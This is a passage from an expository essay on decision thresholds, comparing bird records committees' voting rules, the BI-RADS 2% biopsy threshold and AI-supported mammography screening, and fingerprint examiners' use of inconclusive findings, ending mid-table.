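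In California, nine committee members vote on each record, and none may abstain. During the first round they may consult outsiders but may not lobby one another. The committee accepts a record if at most one member votes against the identification, and rejects it if five or more do. If two to four vote against, the record circulates again with everyone's votes and comments attached. After three rounds without a decision, the members discuss the record at a meeting and vote a final time, when two votes against are enough to reject it. The committee's threshold for accepting a record is therefore that of its second most sceptical member.

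In Minnesota, the majority needed to accept a record depends on how rare the species is. The Minnesota Ornithologists' Union Records Committee's *Committee Membership* lists the votes needed for "casual" species, for the rarer "accidental" ones, and for potential first state records, when three alternates join the seven regular members. BTO notes that Scotland's committee requires six of its seven votes. The last two columns of this table give the chance that a record passes a single round of voting if each member independently accepts it with a probability of 0.9 (a well-supported record) or 0.5 (a doubtful one).

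| Type of record | Voters | Votes against allowed | Well-supported record passes | Doubtful record passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, casual species | 7 | 2 | 97% | 23% |
| Minnesota, most accidental species; Scotland | 7 | 1 | 85% | 6% |
| California, identification | 9 | 1 | 77% | 2% |
| Minnesota, first state records | 10 | 1 | 74% | 1% |

If each of ten voters is 90% likely to accept a well-supported record, the chance that all ten accept it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance of exactly one vote against is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 39%. A rule that allows one vote against therefore accepts the record about 74% of the time, and the record fails about a quarter of the time. But the rule also stops 99% of the records that each expert is only 50% likely to accept.

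Real voters aren't independent, because they read the same file and learned from many of the same books, so they tend to share doubts and mistakes. If all ten always agreed, the well-supported record would pass 90% of the time and the doubtful one 50%, and nine of the voters would add nothing. Actual committees presumably fall in between. California's ban on lobbying in the first round helps keep the votes independent, and the later rounds give good records another chance to pass. Under the table's assumptions, 22% of well-supported records would go to a second round there, and fewer than one in a thousand would fail outright.

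California also has a faster route for easy cases. If a species has at least 20 accepted records and is fairly simple to identify, a record with good photographs, video or sound can pass without a formal vote unless a member objects within two weeks. A mistake is less likely in such cases, and a false record does less damage among 20 or more others.

### What "not accepted" means

A committee commits to an identification when it accepts a record, but when it refuses one it is usually abstaining, like a fingerprint examiner who reports an inconclusive finding. The NIRBC says non-acceptance usually means that the evidence was insufficient, not that the committee believes the observer was mistaken. In *Records not accepted*, a note in the journal *British Birds*, the British committee complained that observers widely misunderstood the term. Its recent reports list such records as "Not Proven".

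The reasons Oregon's committee gave for its refusals in 2024 support this. *Oregon Bird Records Committee* (Janzen, 2025) explains nine of the refusals. In two cases, the committee decided from photographs that a reported Nuttall's Woodpecker was a Downy Woodpecker and a reported Blue Rock-Thrush was a Western Bluebird. It found the evidence inadequate in the other seven. For example, the photographs and video of a possible Chimney Swift could not rule out the similar Vaux's Swift, and nobody had heard the bird call.

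Evidence that others could examine made a large difference. Oregon accepted 53 of the 58 records with photographs or sound recordings (91%), but only two of the seven that rested on sight alone. Part of the gap arises because a bird that stays long enough for a photograph also gives the observer a better view. Both of the accepted sight-only records came from Tim Rodenkirk, who found 11 of the rarities that the committee accepted that year. Two records prove little, but they fit the NIRBC's open acknowledgement that an observer's experience sometimes informs a decision.

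### How often birders and committees are wrong

California's acceptance rate hardly changes from report to report. The committee accepted 86% of records (178 of 208) in its latest report, and 85% in both *The 49th Annual Report of the California Bird Records Committee* (Benson, Garrett and Mutchler) and *The 47th Annual Report of the California Bird Records Committee* (Terrill, Benson and colleagues, 2024). Oregon also accepted 85%. Birds New Zealand accepted 75% (85 of 113), according to its *Records Appraisal Committee annual report for 2024* (2025).

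These figures don't measure how strict a committee is. A strict committee that receives mostly sharp photographs can accept more records than a lenient one that receives mostly short descriptions. The figures also don't measure how many decisions were right. The bird has usually gone by the time anyone votes, so there is no ground truth without a specimen, a DNA sample or an unmistakable photograph. Nobody can therefore calculate the selective risk of an official bird list.

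Later reviews catch some of the errors, both wrong acceptances and wrong refusals. In 2014, a birder photographed a scoter, a kind of sea duck, on Monterey Bay. The California committee at first refused to accept it as a Stejneger's Scoter. It has now accepted the bird as the state's first, after learning more about how to identify the species and getting advice from European experts. The committee also refused a 2020 record of a Willow Warbler, then accepted the bird as a Dusky Warbler after members concluded that a greenish cast in the photographs had made it look like a Willow Warbler.

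An accepted record can also lose its species name even though nobody misread the evidence. In 1992, observers in Dorset found a bird that the British committee accepted as the country's only Lesser Short-toed Lark. Taxonomists later split that species into three, and the committee now lists the bird as one of the three without specifying which, because the evidence that supported the old name isn't enough to choose among the new ones.

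Experts can disagree even after long study. The British Birds Rarities Committee applies special criteria to potential firsts for Britain. It passes those it accepts to a second committee, which re-examines the identification and considers whether the bird arrived naturally. The first committee accepted a Trindade Petrel after two long rounds of voting, but the second did not accept the identification, and the record went back for another vote.

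Controlled tests provide the ground truth that real sightings lack. Farmer, Leonard and Horn (2012), in *Observer Effects and Avian-Call-Count Survey Quality*, built an online survey that imitated counts of birds by ear, using pairs of rare and common species that sound alike. False detections rose from 6% to 22% of all detections as skill declined. Experts made fewer mistakes overall, but they were more likely to falsely report a rare bird than a common one. Moderately skilled observers were more likely to falsely report a common bird. Rewarding observers for correctly detecting rare species did not significantly change this pattern.

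The same test asked observers whether they believed their data were free of errors. More skilled observers were more confident, but about 73% of the confident observers had made at least one error, with little difference between skill levels. A committee therefore learns little from an observer's assurance that there were no mistakes. Sibley Guides' *Overconfidence* suggests a reason, applying to birding the idea that confidence is a feeling that comes from a coherent story, even when the evidence is thin.

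In *Seeing rare birds where there are none*, Bouillard, White and colleagues showed 2,697 people 24 pictures of six common British birds. Self-rated experts named 95% correctly and self-rated novices 35%, so self-rating was a good guide to overall accuracy. But 113 people named at least one bird as a species that is rare in Britain or has never been recorded there in the wild, even though the quiz was called "Common British birds". These 113 rated their own expertise higher than the other participants did. One answer was Scottish Crossbill, which nobody can identify by sight alone.

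Every bird in the quiz was common, so any claim of a rarity had to be wrong. The quiz therefore doesn't show that experts' claims of rarities are usually false. Experts also know the names of more rare birds, and a novice who has never heard of a Red-flanked Bluetail can't report one. Bouillard and colleagues counted "don't know" as an inaccurate answer, so the novices' 35% mixes abstentions with mistakes and can't be used to calculate selective risk. Together, the two tests support trusting experts more on common birds but still asking them for evidence of rare ones.

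### The case against strict committees

Strict committees refuse some true records. If the scoter's photographs were good enough evidence, California's list wrongly lacked a species for about ten years. Massa also warns that birders whose correct sightings go unconfirmed may feel devalued and stop submitting, in which case committees would lose their future records too.

The usual defence is that a false first record harms the list more than a missing one. It adds a species that may never have been there, and later observers and committees may treat it as a precedent, whereas a false fiftieth record barely changes what anyone believes about the species. A mistaken refusal is also easier to correct. The observer keeps the bird on a personal list, the committee keeps the file, and anyone can resubmit the record with substantial new evidence. A false acceptance may go unnoticed because nobody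 has a reason to reopen it.

California's rules weaken this defence somewhat. All members, or all but one, must vote to accept a record before the committee can reverse a refusal made on identification grounds, while a majority vote against a record is enough to reverse an acceptance. An accepted record that gets four votes against on review therefore stays on the list, although a new record with four votes against in the final round would fail. If false records are the greater harm, it is hard to see why an old record should stay on the list despite doubts that would keep a new one off. The rule does prevent the list from changing with every new set of members, which may be useful to the people who rely on it.

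The defence is good for first records but much weaker for the fiftieth record of a distinctive species. Minnesota's sliding majorities and California's fast route both reflect this. eBird's researchers work with billions of observations, so a few false records are unlikely to matter much. Massa notes that researchers can also adjust for differences in observers' skill.

Strictness also biases the accepted records, a problem that the defence leaves out, because committees more often refuse birds that are hard to identify. Only four of California's 30 accepted Red-necked Stints are juveniles, which Benson and colleagues attribute to juveniles being harder to identify. The list therefore gives a wrong picture of the ages of the stints that reach California. Strictness can also make a species look rare after it has become more common, if a committee demands more evidence because the species has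 few accepted records and then refuses most reports for lack of evidence. Good photographs are the best way to prevent this, because they can be strong enough evidence to overcome a low starting probability.

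## Radiologists and the 2% threshold for biopsy

Radiologists who read mammograms (X-rays of the breast) recommend a biopsy once the chance of cancer exceeds about 2%, even though a suspicion at that level is probably false. In a biopsy, a doctor takes a small sample of tissue for a pathologist to examine. This threshold is much lower than that of a bird records committee, which may refuse a sighting that is probably genuine. Unlike most foragers and birders, radiologists have written their thresholds down as percentages, so researchers can compare them with the number of cancers found.

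### The categories and their probabilities

In the 1980s, mammography reports often used vague wording that varied from one institution to another. The American College of Radiology responded with the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, or BI-RADS, which it first published in the early 1990s. Kaplan and Aydemir (2026), in *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?*, note that a 1999 US regulation required every mammography report to include a final BI-RADS category. They give these definitions:

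| Category | Meaning | Probability of cancer | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | not stated | More images, or comparison with old ones |
| 1 and 2 | Negative; benign | essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | above 0%, up to 2% | New images after six months |
| 4A | Low suspicion | above 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
| 4B | Moderate suspicion | above 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
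| 4C | High suspicion | above 50%, below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | known | Treatment |

A woman without symptoms starts with a screening mammogram. If something on it needs a closer look, the radiologist assigns category 0 and calls her back for more images. Category 0 is a way of abstaining until there is more evidence. The radiologist can assign category 3 only after this fuller examination.

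Kaplan and Aydemir report that the 2025 edition of BI-RADS kept the definitions and probability ranges for categories 0 to 5, and the list of changes for the American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025) includes no new ranges. In *BI-RADS v2025*, Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026) say the main extension is that radiologists now also use categories 4A, 4B and 4C for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the breast.

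Radiologists apply the 2% limit largely by looking for particular shapes. Lee, Talati and colleagues (2018), in *BI-RADS 3*, list the three main mammogram findings that qualify as probably benign: a single group of round specks of calcium, a smooth-edged mass without calcium, and a patch of denser tissue that doesn't distort its surroundings. Kaplan and Aydemir put the cancer rate for specks in fine lines or branches at roughly 50% to 70%, compared with 7% to 29% for the other suspicious kinds of specks. So a radiologist can follow the 2% rule without estimating a percentage, as long as researchers have matched the shapes to the right cancer rates.

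### What a 2% threshold implies

In the threshold formula, *C*/(*C* + *G*), *G* is now the benefit of a biopsy to a woman who has cancer, and *C* the harm of one to a woman who doesn't. Setting the formula equal to 2% gives

*C* = 0.02 × (*C* + *G*), so 0.98 × *C* = 0.02 × *G*, and *G* = 49 × *C*.

Of 50 women whose findings each have exactly a 2% chance of being cancer, one on average has cancer and 49 don't. Someone indifferent between doing all 50 biopsies and doing none therefore values the one diagnosis as much as sparing 49 women an unneeded procedure. For that person, the harm of acting wrongly is 1/49 of the benefit of acting rightly, whereas for a forager who insists on 99.9% certainty, it is 999 times the benefit.

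The ratio is so low because a biopsy is a further test. An unneeded biopsy causes pain, worry and expense, with some risk of complications, but doctors don't remove a breast or give chemotherapy on a 2% suspicion. In Pauker and Kassirer's terms, 2% is a testing threshold, and the threshold for treatment is far higher.

Even when the probability of cancer is 95%, the radiologist wants a tissue sample, and a benign result may not rule cancer out. StatPearls, an online medical reference, says a benign biopsy of a category 5 finding should still lead to a consultation with a surgeon. Suppose a biopsy misses three cancers in a hundred and never reports cancer where there is none. A benign result would lower a 10% probability to about 0.3%, but a 95% probability only to about 36%. A woman who started at 95% would still be far above the threshold for another test.

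### Where the 2% came from

The figure of 49 to 1 is only an interpretation of the 2% limit, which grew out of studies of women whose doctors watched a lesion instead of removing it. In the largest early study, published in 1991, the radiologist Edward Sickles followed 3,184 consecutive lesions that nobody could feel and that looked probably benign on a mammogram. Each woman was meant to have four mammograms over three to three and a half years.

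Seventeen of the lesions, or 0.5%, turned out to be cancer. In 15 of the 17 cases, a change on the mammogram revealed the cancer before anyone could feel a lump. All 17 cancers were at stage 0 or 1, the earliest stages, and none of the women had any sign of a tumour when Sickles reported the results. So the study supported watching such lesions, but it did not test 2% as a cutoff. The observed rate was about a quarter of that, and 2% seems to be a round upper limit with some margin.

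During the wait, Lee and colleagues describe taking new images at 6, 12 and 24 months, with a biopsy if the lesion grows or starts to look suspicious. If it stays the same for two years, the radiologist can reclassify it as benign. *Six-Month Follow-Up Appropriate for BI-RADS 3 Findings on Mammography*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), adds a second condition for category 3, that any cancer present must be unlikely to spread before the next examination.

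This changes the meaning of *G*. The alternative to a biopsy today is a biopsy in six months if the lesion changes, so *G* is only what a woman with cancer gains from the earlier diagnosis. Suppose finding her cancer is worth 490 times the harm of an unneeded biopsy, and re-imaging preserves nine-tenths of that value. The gain from acting now is then 49, and the threshold is 2%. Without re-imaging, the gain would be the full 490 and the threshold would fall to about 0.2%. (Both figures ignore the burden of the extra visits.) A 2% threshold is therefore reasonable only where women can and do return for re-imaging.

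BI-RADS also lets radiologists depart from the usual next step without changing the category. Ulrich Bick, a Berlin radiologist, explained the reason in AuntMinnie's *New BI-RADS uncouples assessment and management* (2014). Previously, a radiologist who wanted a biopsy for a probably benign lesion had to consider moving it up to category 4 to justify the biopsy, which would have overstated the probability of cancer. Now the radiologist can report the lesion as probably benign but still recommend a biopsy, for instance because of the woman's circumstances. Kaplan and Aydemir warn that such reports may be harder to interpret across institutions, since the same category can now come with different advice.

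### Whether the cancer rates match

Orel and colleagues (1999), in *BI-RADS Categorization as a Predictor of Malignancy*, reviewed 1,312 localizations, procedures in which a radiologist marks a lesion that nobody can feel so that a surgeon can find and remove it. They found cancer in 2% of the category 3 lesions, 30% of those in category 4 and 97% of those in category 5. All three rates fit the ranges for their categories, but the 30% is a weak test because the range for category 4 is 2% to 95%. The category 3 lesions were also unusual, since somebody had decided to remove them rather than watch them.

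The cancer rate in category 5 has not always reached the minimum of 95%. Kaplan and Aydemir cite a large series with cancer rates of 34% in category 4 and 81% in category 5. They say that it confirms the ranges, but the category 5 rate is well below the minimum. Overestimating the risk probably made little difference to the women's care, because a doctor would recommend a biopsy at 81% as well as at 95%.

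An error matters more near 2%, where there is also much more evidence. The National Mammography Database gathers results from hundreds of US facilities. Berg, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Cancer Yield and Patterns of Follow-up for BI-RADS Category 3*, used it to study women whose findings fell into category 3 after a recall from screening. Among the 43,628 who accepted surveillance, doctors diagnosed 810 cancers within two years, a rate of 1.86%. Another 1,574 women had a biopsy straight away, and 4.6% of them had cancer. The combined rate for the two groups is 1.95%, just under the 2% threshold.

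Elezaby, Mao and colleagues, in *Utilization and Cancer Yield of Probably Benign Assessment Category*, studied diagnostic mammograms in the same database. They found 2,009 cancers among 220,672 women in category 3, or 0.91%. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a 2025 review, cites a lower rate of 0.39% at two years, close to the rate among women with normal results. The review reports that several screening programmes now allow a first follow-up at 12 months instead of six.

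Berg and colleagues argue for keeping the six-month visit because doctors found 57.8% of the cancers at or before six months. The timing alone is weaker evidence than it seems, since doctors find cancers when they look for them, and they were scheduled to look at six months. RSNA reports a stronger reason. Of the invasive cancers that doctors diagnosed within six months and for which they had checked the lymph nodes, 12% had already spread to the nodes, so waiting was less safe for these women than for those in Sickles's study.

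Some groups can also have a cancer rate above 2% when the average is below it. Elezaby and colleagues found that the odds of cancer were about four times as high when the finding involved calcifications, and nearly four times as high for women over 70. If the rate in some group of younger women were 0.7%, odds 3.77 times as high would mean a rate of about 2.6%. For women who have had breast cancer before, RSNA quotes a preliminary estimate by Wendie Berg, the study's lead author, that the rate could be as high as 15%. The probability of cancer before the scan therefore matters as well as the appearance of the finding, just as a bird's rarity matters when identifying it.

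The subdivisions of category 4 usually rank lesions correctly by cancer risk, but the cancer rate in each one varies from place to place. In one hospital's series of 2,433 biopsies, described in the over-detection review, about 8.8% of the 4A lesions were cancer, which is within the range for 4A. *Correlation Between BI-RADS 4 Subcategories and Histopathological Outcomes in Mexican Women* found higher rates: 17.5% of 40 lesions in 4A, 70% of 30 in 4B and 86.7% of 30 in 4C. The first two exceed their ranges, although the paper calls the results broadly consistent with BI-RADS. Chance could explain the 4A result, because if the true rate were 10%, a sample of 40 lesions would include seven or more cancers about one time in ten. Chance is a less likely explanation for 4B, where a true rate of 50% would produce a result at least this high about one time in fifty.

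MRI shows similar variation. Graziano, Lago and colleagues (2025), in *Refining the assessment of BI-RADS 4 lesions on breast magnetic resonance imaging*, cite a meta-analysis of 2,556 lesions in which the cancer rate ranged from 2.5% to 18.3% in 4A, 23.5% to 57.1% in 4B and 58.0% to 95.2% in 4C. A woman with a 4A result can be fairly confident that her risk is lower than that of a woman with a 4C result at the same hospital, but less confident that it is below 10%.

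### One threshold, many readers

Some of the variation arises because radiologists interpret the same images differently. Lee and colleagues report considerable disagreement over category 3 in both mammography and MRI, and say that radiologists often overuse the category when they aren't sure what to do with a finding. They describe an ultrasound study in which researchers reinterpreted the examinations using fixed criteria and changed the category in 19.3% of cases. Of the 225 patients affected, 213 moved down to "benign" and 12 moved up to "suspicious".

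So for many of those radiologists, category 3 covered both lesions with a small risk of cancer and lesions they didn't want to call benign. Their stated threshold was a 2% risk, but any uncertainty could lead them to order more images. Cautious radiologists also lower the category's average cancer rate by adding harmless lesions to it, so a rate below 2% doesn't show that radiologists have kept out the lesions that belong in category 4.

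Better images can reduce the use of category 3 without any change in the rule. Lee and colleagues cite a study of digital breast tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles to separate overlapping tissue. Over three years, the share of diagnostic mammograms in category 3 fell from 33.3% to 16.4%, while the share in categories 4 and 5 stayed the same. Many findings that radiologists would once have watched turned out to be normal tissue.

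The 2025 edition adds the outcomes of category 3 findings to the basic audit, in which facilities review their own results. This should help them notice overuse of the category and missed cancers, but a small facility will need several years of data. If 200 women a year had category 3 findings and the cancer rate was exactly 2%, the facility would expect only four cancers, so finding two or six in a single year would mean little.

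### Whether the threshold should be higher

Most biopsies at the low end of category 4 find no cancer, so researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, tested whether doctors could safely watch more lesions. A radiologist with 29 years of experience examined 124 lesions in categories 4 and 5 without knowing the outcomes. For each lesion, the radiologist separately estimated the probabilities of invasive cancer and of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that remain inside a milk duct and may never become dangerous. Thirty-five of the lesions proved to be invasive cancer or DCIS.

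The estimates ranked the lesions well. A randomly chosen malignant lesion would have a higher estimate than a randomly chosen benign one about 89% of the time. The researchers then worked out what would have happened if the cutoff for biopsy had been higher, testing three values, and if every lesion below the cutoff had been imaged again at six months.

| Biopsy only if the estimate is at least | Biopsies avoided | Invasive cancers delayed | DCIS delayed |
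|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for either disease | 22% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% for invasive cancer or 50% for DCIS | 48% | 1 | 4 |
| 10% for invasive cancer, whatever the DCIS estimate | 56% | 2 | 8 |

The invasive cancers with delayed diagnoses measured 3 millimetres or less. The middle row shows a separate threshold for each disease, based on the harm of a delay. These thresholds would have avoided nearly half of the biopsies, but one of the four DCIS cases whose diagnosis they would have delayed was high-grade, the kind more likely to become invasive within a few years.

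These results come from too few lesions to justify a change in practice. A 22% reduction is about 27 lesions, and if 5% of such lesions were cancer, a sample of 27 would contain none about a quarter of the time. All the estimates also came from one very experienced person. Radiologists who disagree about category 3 may not be able to tell a lesion with an 8% chance of cancer from one with a 12% chance, and a cutoff that is safe for the expert could be unsafe for them.

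The 2,433 biopsies in the over-detection review included 1,083 lesions in category 4A, of which about 95 were cancer. Watching all of these lesions instead of doing biopsies would have avoided about 988 benign biopsies and delayed about 95 diagnoses, or roughly ten biopsies avoided for each delay. This would be worthwhile only if a delayed diagnosis is less than about ten times as bad as an unneeded biopsy, which seems plausible for low-grade DCIS but much less so for an aggressive invasive cancer.

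The strongest practical objection to raising the threshold is that many women don't return for follow-up. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which 83.3% of women in category 3 attended the six-month visit, 75.9% the 12-month visit and only 53.9% the 24-month visit. In the database that Berg and colleagues used, 72.5% of the women still under surveillance had a mammogram at six months. A higher threshold would leave lesions with a greater chance of cancer to the same follow-up visits that many women miss. On present evidence, the case for raising the threshold is best for suspected low-grade DCIS, at clinics that can make sure women return.

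### Using an AI score to assign a second reader

A threshold can also determine how many people read an image. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI software could pick out the examinations that most needed the second reader. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or the standard two readers.

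The software scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for the higher scores, marks on the areas that the software rated as suspicious. The radiologists decided which women to recall.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
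| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Sensitivity is the percentage of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. In the AI group, screening found 338 cancers and there were 82 interval cancers, so sensitivity was 338/(338 + 82), or 80.5%. Specificity is the percentage of women without cancer who correctly got a clear result. It was 98.5% in both groups, so about 15 in every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result is still reassuring, because the main worry about removing a reader was that screening would miss more cancers.

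The rise in sensitivity can't show how many women benefited, because sensitivity counts each cancer found as a success whether or not it would ever have caused harm. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 or so would probably have been found at the next screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm. Kaplan and Aydemir cite an estimate that 15.4% of the cancers found by screening women aged 50 to 74 every two years are of this kind.

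The trial gave a second reader only to examinations with a score of 10. The software's developers had scaled the score so that each of its ten levels would contain about a tenth of screening examinations. The cutoff therefore set the share of examinations to read twice, rather than the probability of cancer that called for a second reading, and the researchers did not choose it by weighing missed cancers against radiologists' time. Fixing the share made the workload predictable. Reading every examination twice takes 200 readings per 100 women, while reading only a tenth of them twice takes 110. That is a reduction of 45%, close to the 44% in the trial's interim results.

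Concentrating the second readings makes sense if most cancers are in the top tenth. As an invented example, suppose that 50 in 1,000 women in that tenth have cancer, compared with 1 in 1,000 of the rest, and that a tenth of all cancers are missed by the first reader but caught by the second. A second reading would then find one extra cancer per 200 examinations in the top tenth, but only one per 10,000 elsewhere. But the trial can't show how much of its benefit came from this sorting, because the radiologists also had the software's scores and marks.

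The trial also didn't compare different cutoffs, so a tenth may not be the best share of mammograms to read twice. A second reading for the highest-scoring fifth would still cut the workload by 40%, and one for the highest-scoring twentieth would cut it by 47.5%. Since a stricter cutoff saves so little extra time, a screening programme unsure where to set it could reasonably have more mammograms read twice. It should also check the scores on its own patients first. With different X-ray machines or an older population, much more or less than a tenth of the examinations might score 10, and the cancers might be spread differently among the scores.

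## Fingerprint examiners and the inconclusive finding

Radiologists have a written threshold for biopsy, but fingerprint examiners in the United States have no such number for making an identification. Each examiner judges whether two prints are similar enough to conclude that the same person left both. A false identification can help convict an innocent person, and a missed one can let a guilty person go free. Examiners can also decline to decide by answering "inconclusive", and they often do. Researchers have tested examiners on thousands of pairs of prints whose sources were known, so their answers can be checked in a way that bird committees' decisions rarely can. Even so, the error rate in these tests can be below 1% or above 15%, depending on how researchers count inconclusive answers.

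### How examiners compare two prints

A latent print is a mark that someone leaves unintentionally at a crime scene. It is often small or smudged and may overlap with other prints. Examiners compare it with an exemplar, a print taken from a known person under controlled conditions. The exemplar may come from a suspect, from someone with a good reason to be at the scene, or from a search of a police database. In a search, the computer only lists the most similar prints on file, and an examiner decides whether any of them matches.

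The usual method has four steps: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. During analysis, the examiner looks at the latent print alone. If it has too little detail to be worth comparing, the examiner records "no value" and stops. Otherwise the examiner puts the two prints side by side and looks for features that agree or differ, mainly minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. The examiner then chooses one of three conclusions. "Identification" (in older reports, "individualization") means the prints came from the same source, "exclusion" means they came from different sources, and "inconclusive" means the examiner can't tell.

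In verification, a second examiner checks the result. The professional guidelines in use around 2011 required this for identifications but left it optional for exclusions and inconclusive findings. Verification is a better safeguard when it is blind, meaning the second examiner doesn't know what the first concluded.

Examiners commit to an answer when they report an identification or exclusion, and abstain when they report "no value" or "inconclusive." Identification and exclusion need separate thresholds because they rest on different evidence. One clear difference that distortion can't explain may be enough to exclude a person, whereas an identification needs extensive agreement between the prints.

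### From counting points to judging sufficiency

Many police forces once required a minimum number of matching minutiae. In 1973 the International Association for Identification, a professional body, resolved that there was no basis for any fixed minimum. *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) reports that Britain and most American agencies have since dropped their minimums. In a 2011 Interpol survey, 44 of 73 countries still used one, and 24 of those required at least 12 minutiae.

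Where no set number of matching features is required, examiners decide for themselves whether the agreement is sufficient, based on how clear the features are and how unusual their arrangement is. The United States has no binding national standard for how much agreement is enough. In *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts*, Aggadi, Coon and Busey (2025) gave participants a definition in the current style, under which an identification requires "extremely strong support" for a common source. The examiner must also think it unlikely that any other finger would leave a print with matching details. An examiner could reasonably judge that a print meets this definition at odds of a thousand to one or of a billion to one, so examiners who follow it may apply very different thresholds.

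Counting still plays a part in examiners' decisions, though. Ulery and colleagues asked 170 examiners to mark the features they relied on in 22 pairs of prints each. When examiners marked more than seven corresponding minutiae on a matching pair, most of them identified it. Only 1% of identifications had fewer than seven. Adding the clarity of the prints to a statistical model barely improved its predictions of which pairs each examiner would identify.

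But examiners count different numbers of minutiae in the same prints. Some tend to mark more than others, with a standard deviation of 2.8 between examiners, which is large when decisions typically change between six and nine. An examiner who had marked 10 corresponding minutiae had about a 90% chance of making an identification. For a different examiner to have the same chance of identifying the pair, the first had to have marked 17. A fixed minimum would therefore be less objective than it sounds. A minimum of 12, which many countries require, would also have failed to prevent the one false identification in this experiment, because that examiner marked 14 corresponding minutiae.

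### Two large tests of accuracy

In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked a print from the Madrid train bombings to an innocent man, and a committee that reviewed the laboratory's methods called for tests of examiners' accuracy. The first large test was Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues' *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011). It tested 169 examiners, mostly volunteers, with a median of ten years' experience. Each compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 520 matching and 224 non-matching pairs. The researchers searched a database of 580 million fingers for close lookalikes to make the non-matching pairs difficult.

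Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues ran a similar test in 2022 and published it as *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025). They assigned each of 156 examiners 20 matching and 80 non-matching pairs from a pool of 300. Some participants didn't finish. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, count 2,830 responses to matching pairs and 11,394 to non-matching ones.

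This table leaves out the prints examiners judged to be of no value. The 2011 figures for inconclusive findings come from Luby and Kadane's (2025) reanalysis, *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*.

| Share of comparisons | 2011 test | 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| Non-matching pairs: false identification | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Non-matching pairs: inconclusive | 21% | 16% |
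| Matching pairs: false exclusion | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Matching pairs: inconclusive | 47% | 21% |

In both tests, examiners wrongly excluded matching pairs far more often than they wrongly identified non-matching ones. They also abstained more often on matching pairs. The two tests used different prints, so the fall in inconclusive findings doesn't show that examiners became bolder. "No value" decisions, which are also abstentions, made up 16% of all responses to matching pairs and 17% of those to non-matching pairs in the 2025 test.

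The 0.1% for 2011 comes from six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints that the examiners had considered good enough to identify. Five examiners made them, and no two made the same one, so a blind check by a second examiner would probably have caught all six. False exclusions were much more widespread. 85% of examiners made at least one, although 65% of participants had said they weren't aware of having made one since their training.

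A second opinion would catch most false exclusions too, but not as reliably. If two examiners' errors were unrelated, both would exclude the same matching pair about 0.56% of the time (0.075 × 0.075). Ulery and colleagues estimate the true figure at 0.85%, because some pairs are distorted in ways that mislead many people. That is still about a ninth of a single examiner's 7.5% error rate. Many laboratories still don't verify exclusions, partly because there are so many.

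The 2025 test addressed a newer danger from larger databases. According to draft instructions for participants, Noblis' *Latent Print Black Box Study 2022* (2022), the FBI's database had grown from about 58 million people to 128 million, so a search could now find closer lookalikes. This is a distribution shift, because the same amount of agreement is more likely to occur by chance in a larger database. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that false identifications had become more common. One participant made most of the false identifications, and without that person the rate would have been at most about half as high. Again, no two examiners made the same false identification, but 15% of the false exclusions occurred more than once.

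A false identification rate of 0.2% is the share of *non-matching pairs* that examiners identified, not the share of identifications that were wrong. In the 2025 test, 0.2% of 11,394 responses to non-matching pairs is about 23 false identifications, and 62.6% of 2,830 responses to matching pairs is about 1,772 correct ones. So about 1.3% of the identifications were wrong, which is the selective risk of an identification in that test. As with rare birds, the same evidence deserves less trust when matches are less common. At the same rates, about 0.3% of identifications would have been wrong with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, and about 24% if only one pair in a hundred had matched.

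Nobody knows how well these rates describe real cases. The participants knew they were being tested, and Luby and Kadane point out that this could have affected them in either direction. They may have been more cautious than usual because a low rate of false identifications would help their profession in court, or less cautious because nobody would go to prison as a result of their answers.

### What happens when the threshold moves

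An examiner's thresholds could change from one case to the next without anyone noticing. In *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, Thompson (2023) uses signal detection theory to work out the consequences. In this theory, each pair of prints has a score for how similar it looks to the examiner. Matching pairs usually score higher than non-matching ones, but the two groups overlap. The examiner reports an identification if the score is above one threshold, an exclusion if it is below a second, lower threshold, and "inconclusive" if it falls in between.

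In a simplified model, the scores of non-matching pairs follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of matching pairs follow the same curve centred on 3. The weight of an identification is how many times more likely it is for a matching pair than for a non-matching one.

| Cutoff for identification | Matching pairs identified | Non-matching pairs identified | Weight of an identification |
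|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 50% | 0.135% | about 370 to 1 |
| 2.5 | 69% | 0.62% | about 111 to 1 |
| 2.0 | 84% | 2.3% | about 37 to 1 |

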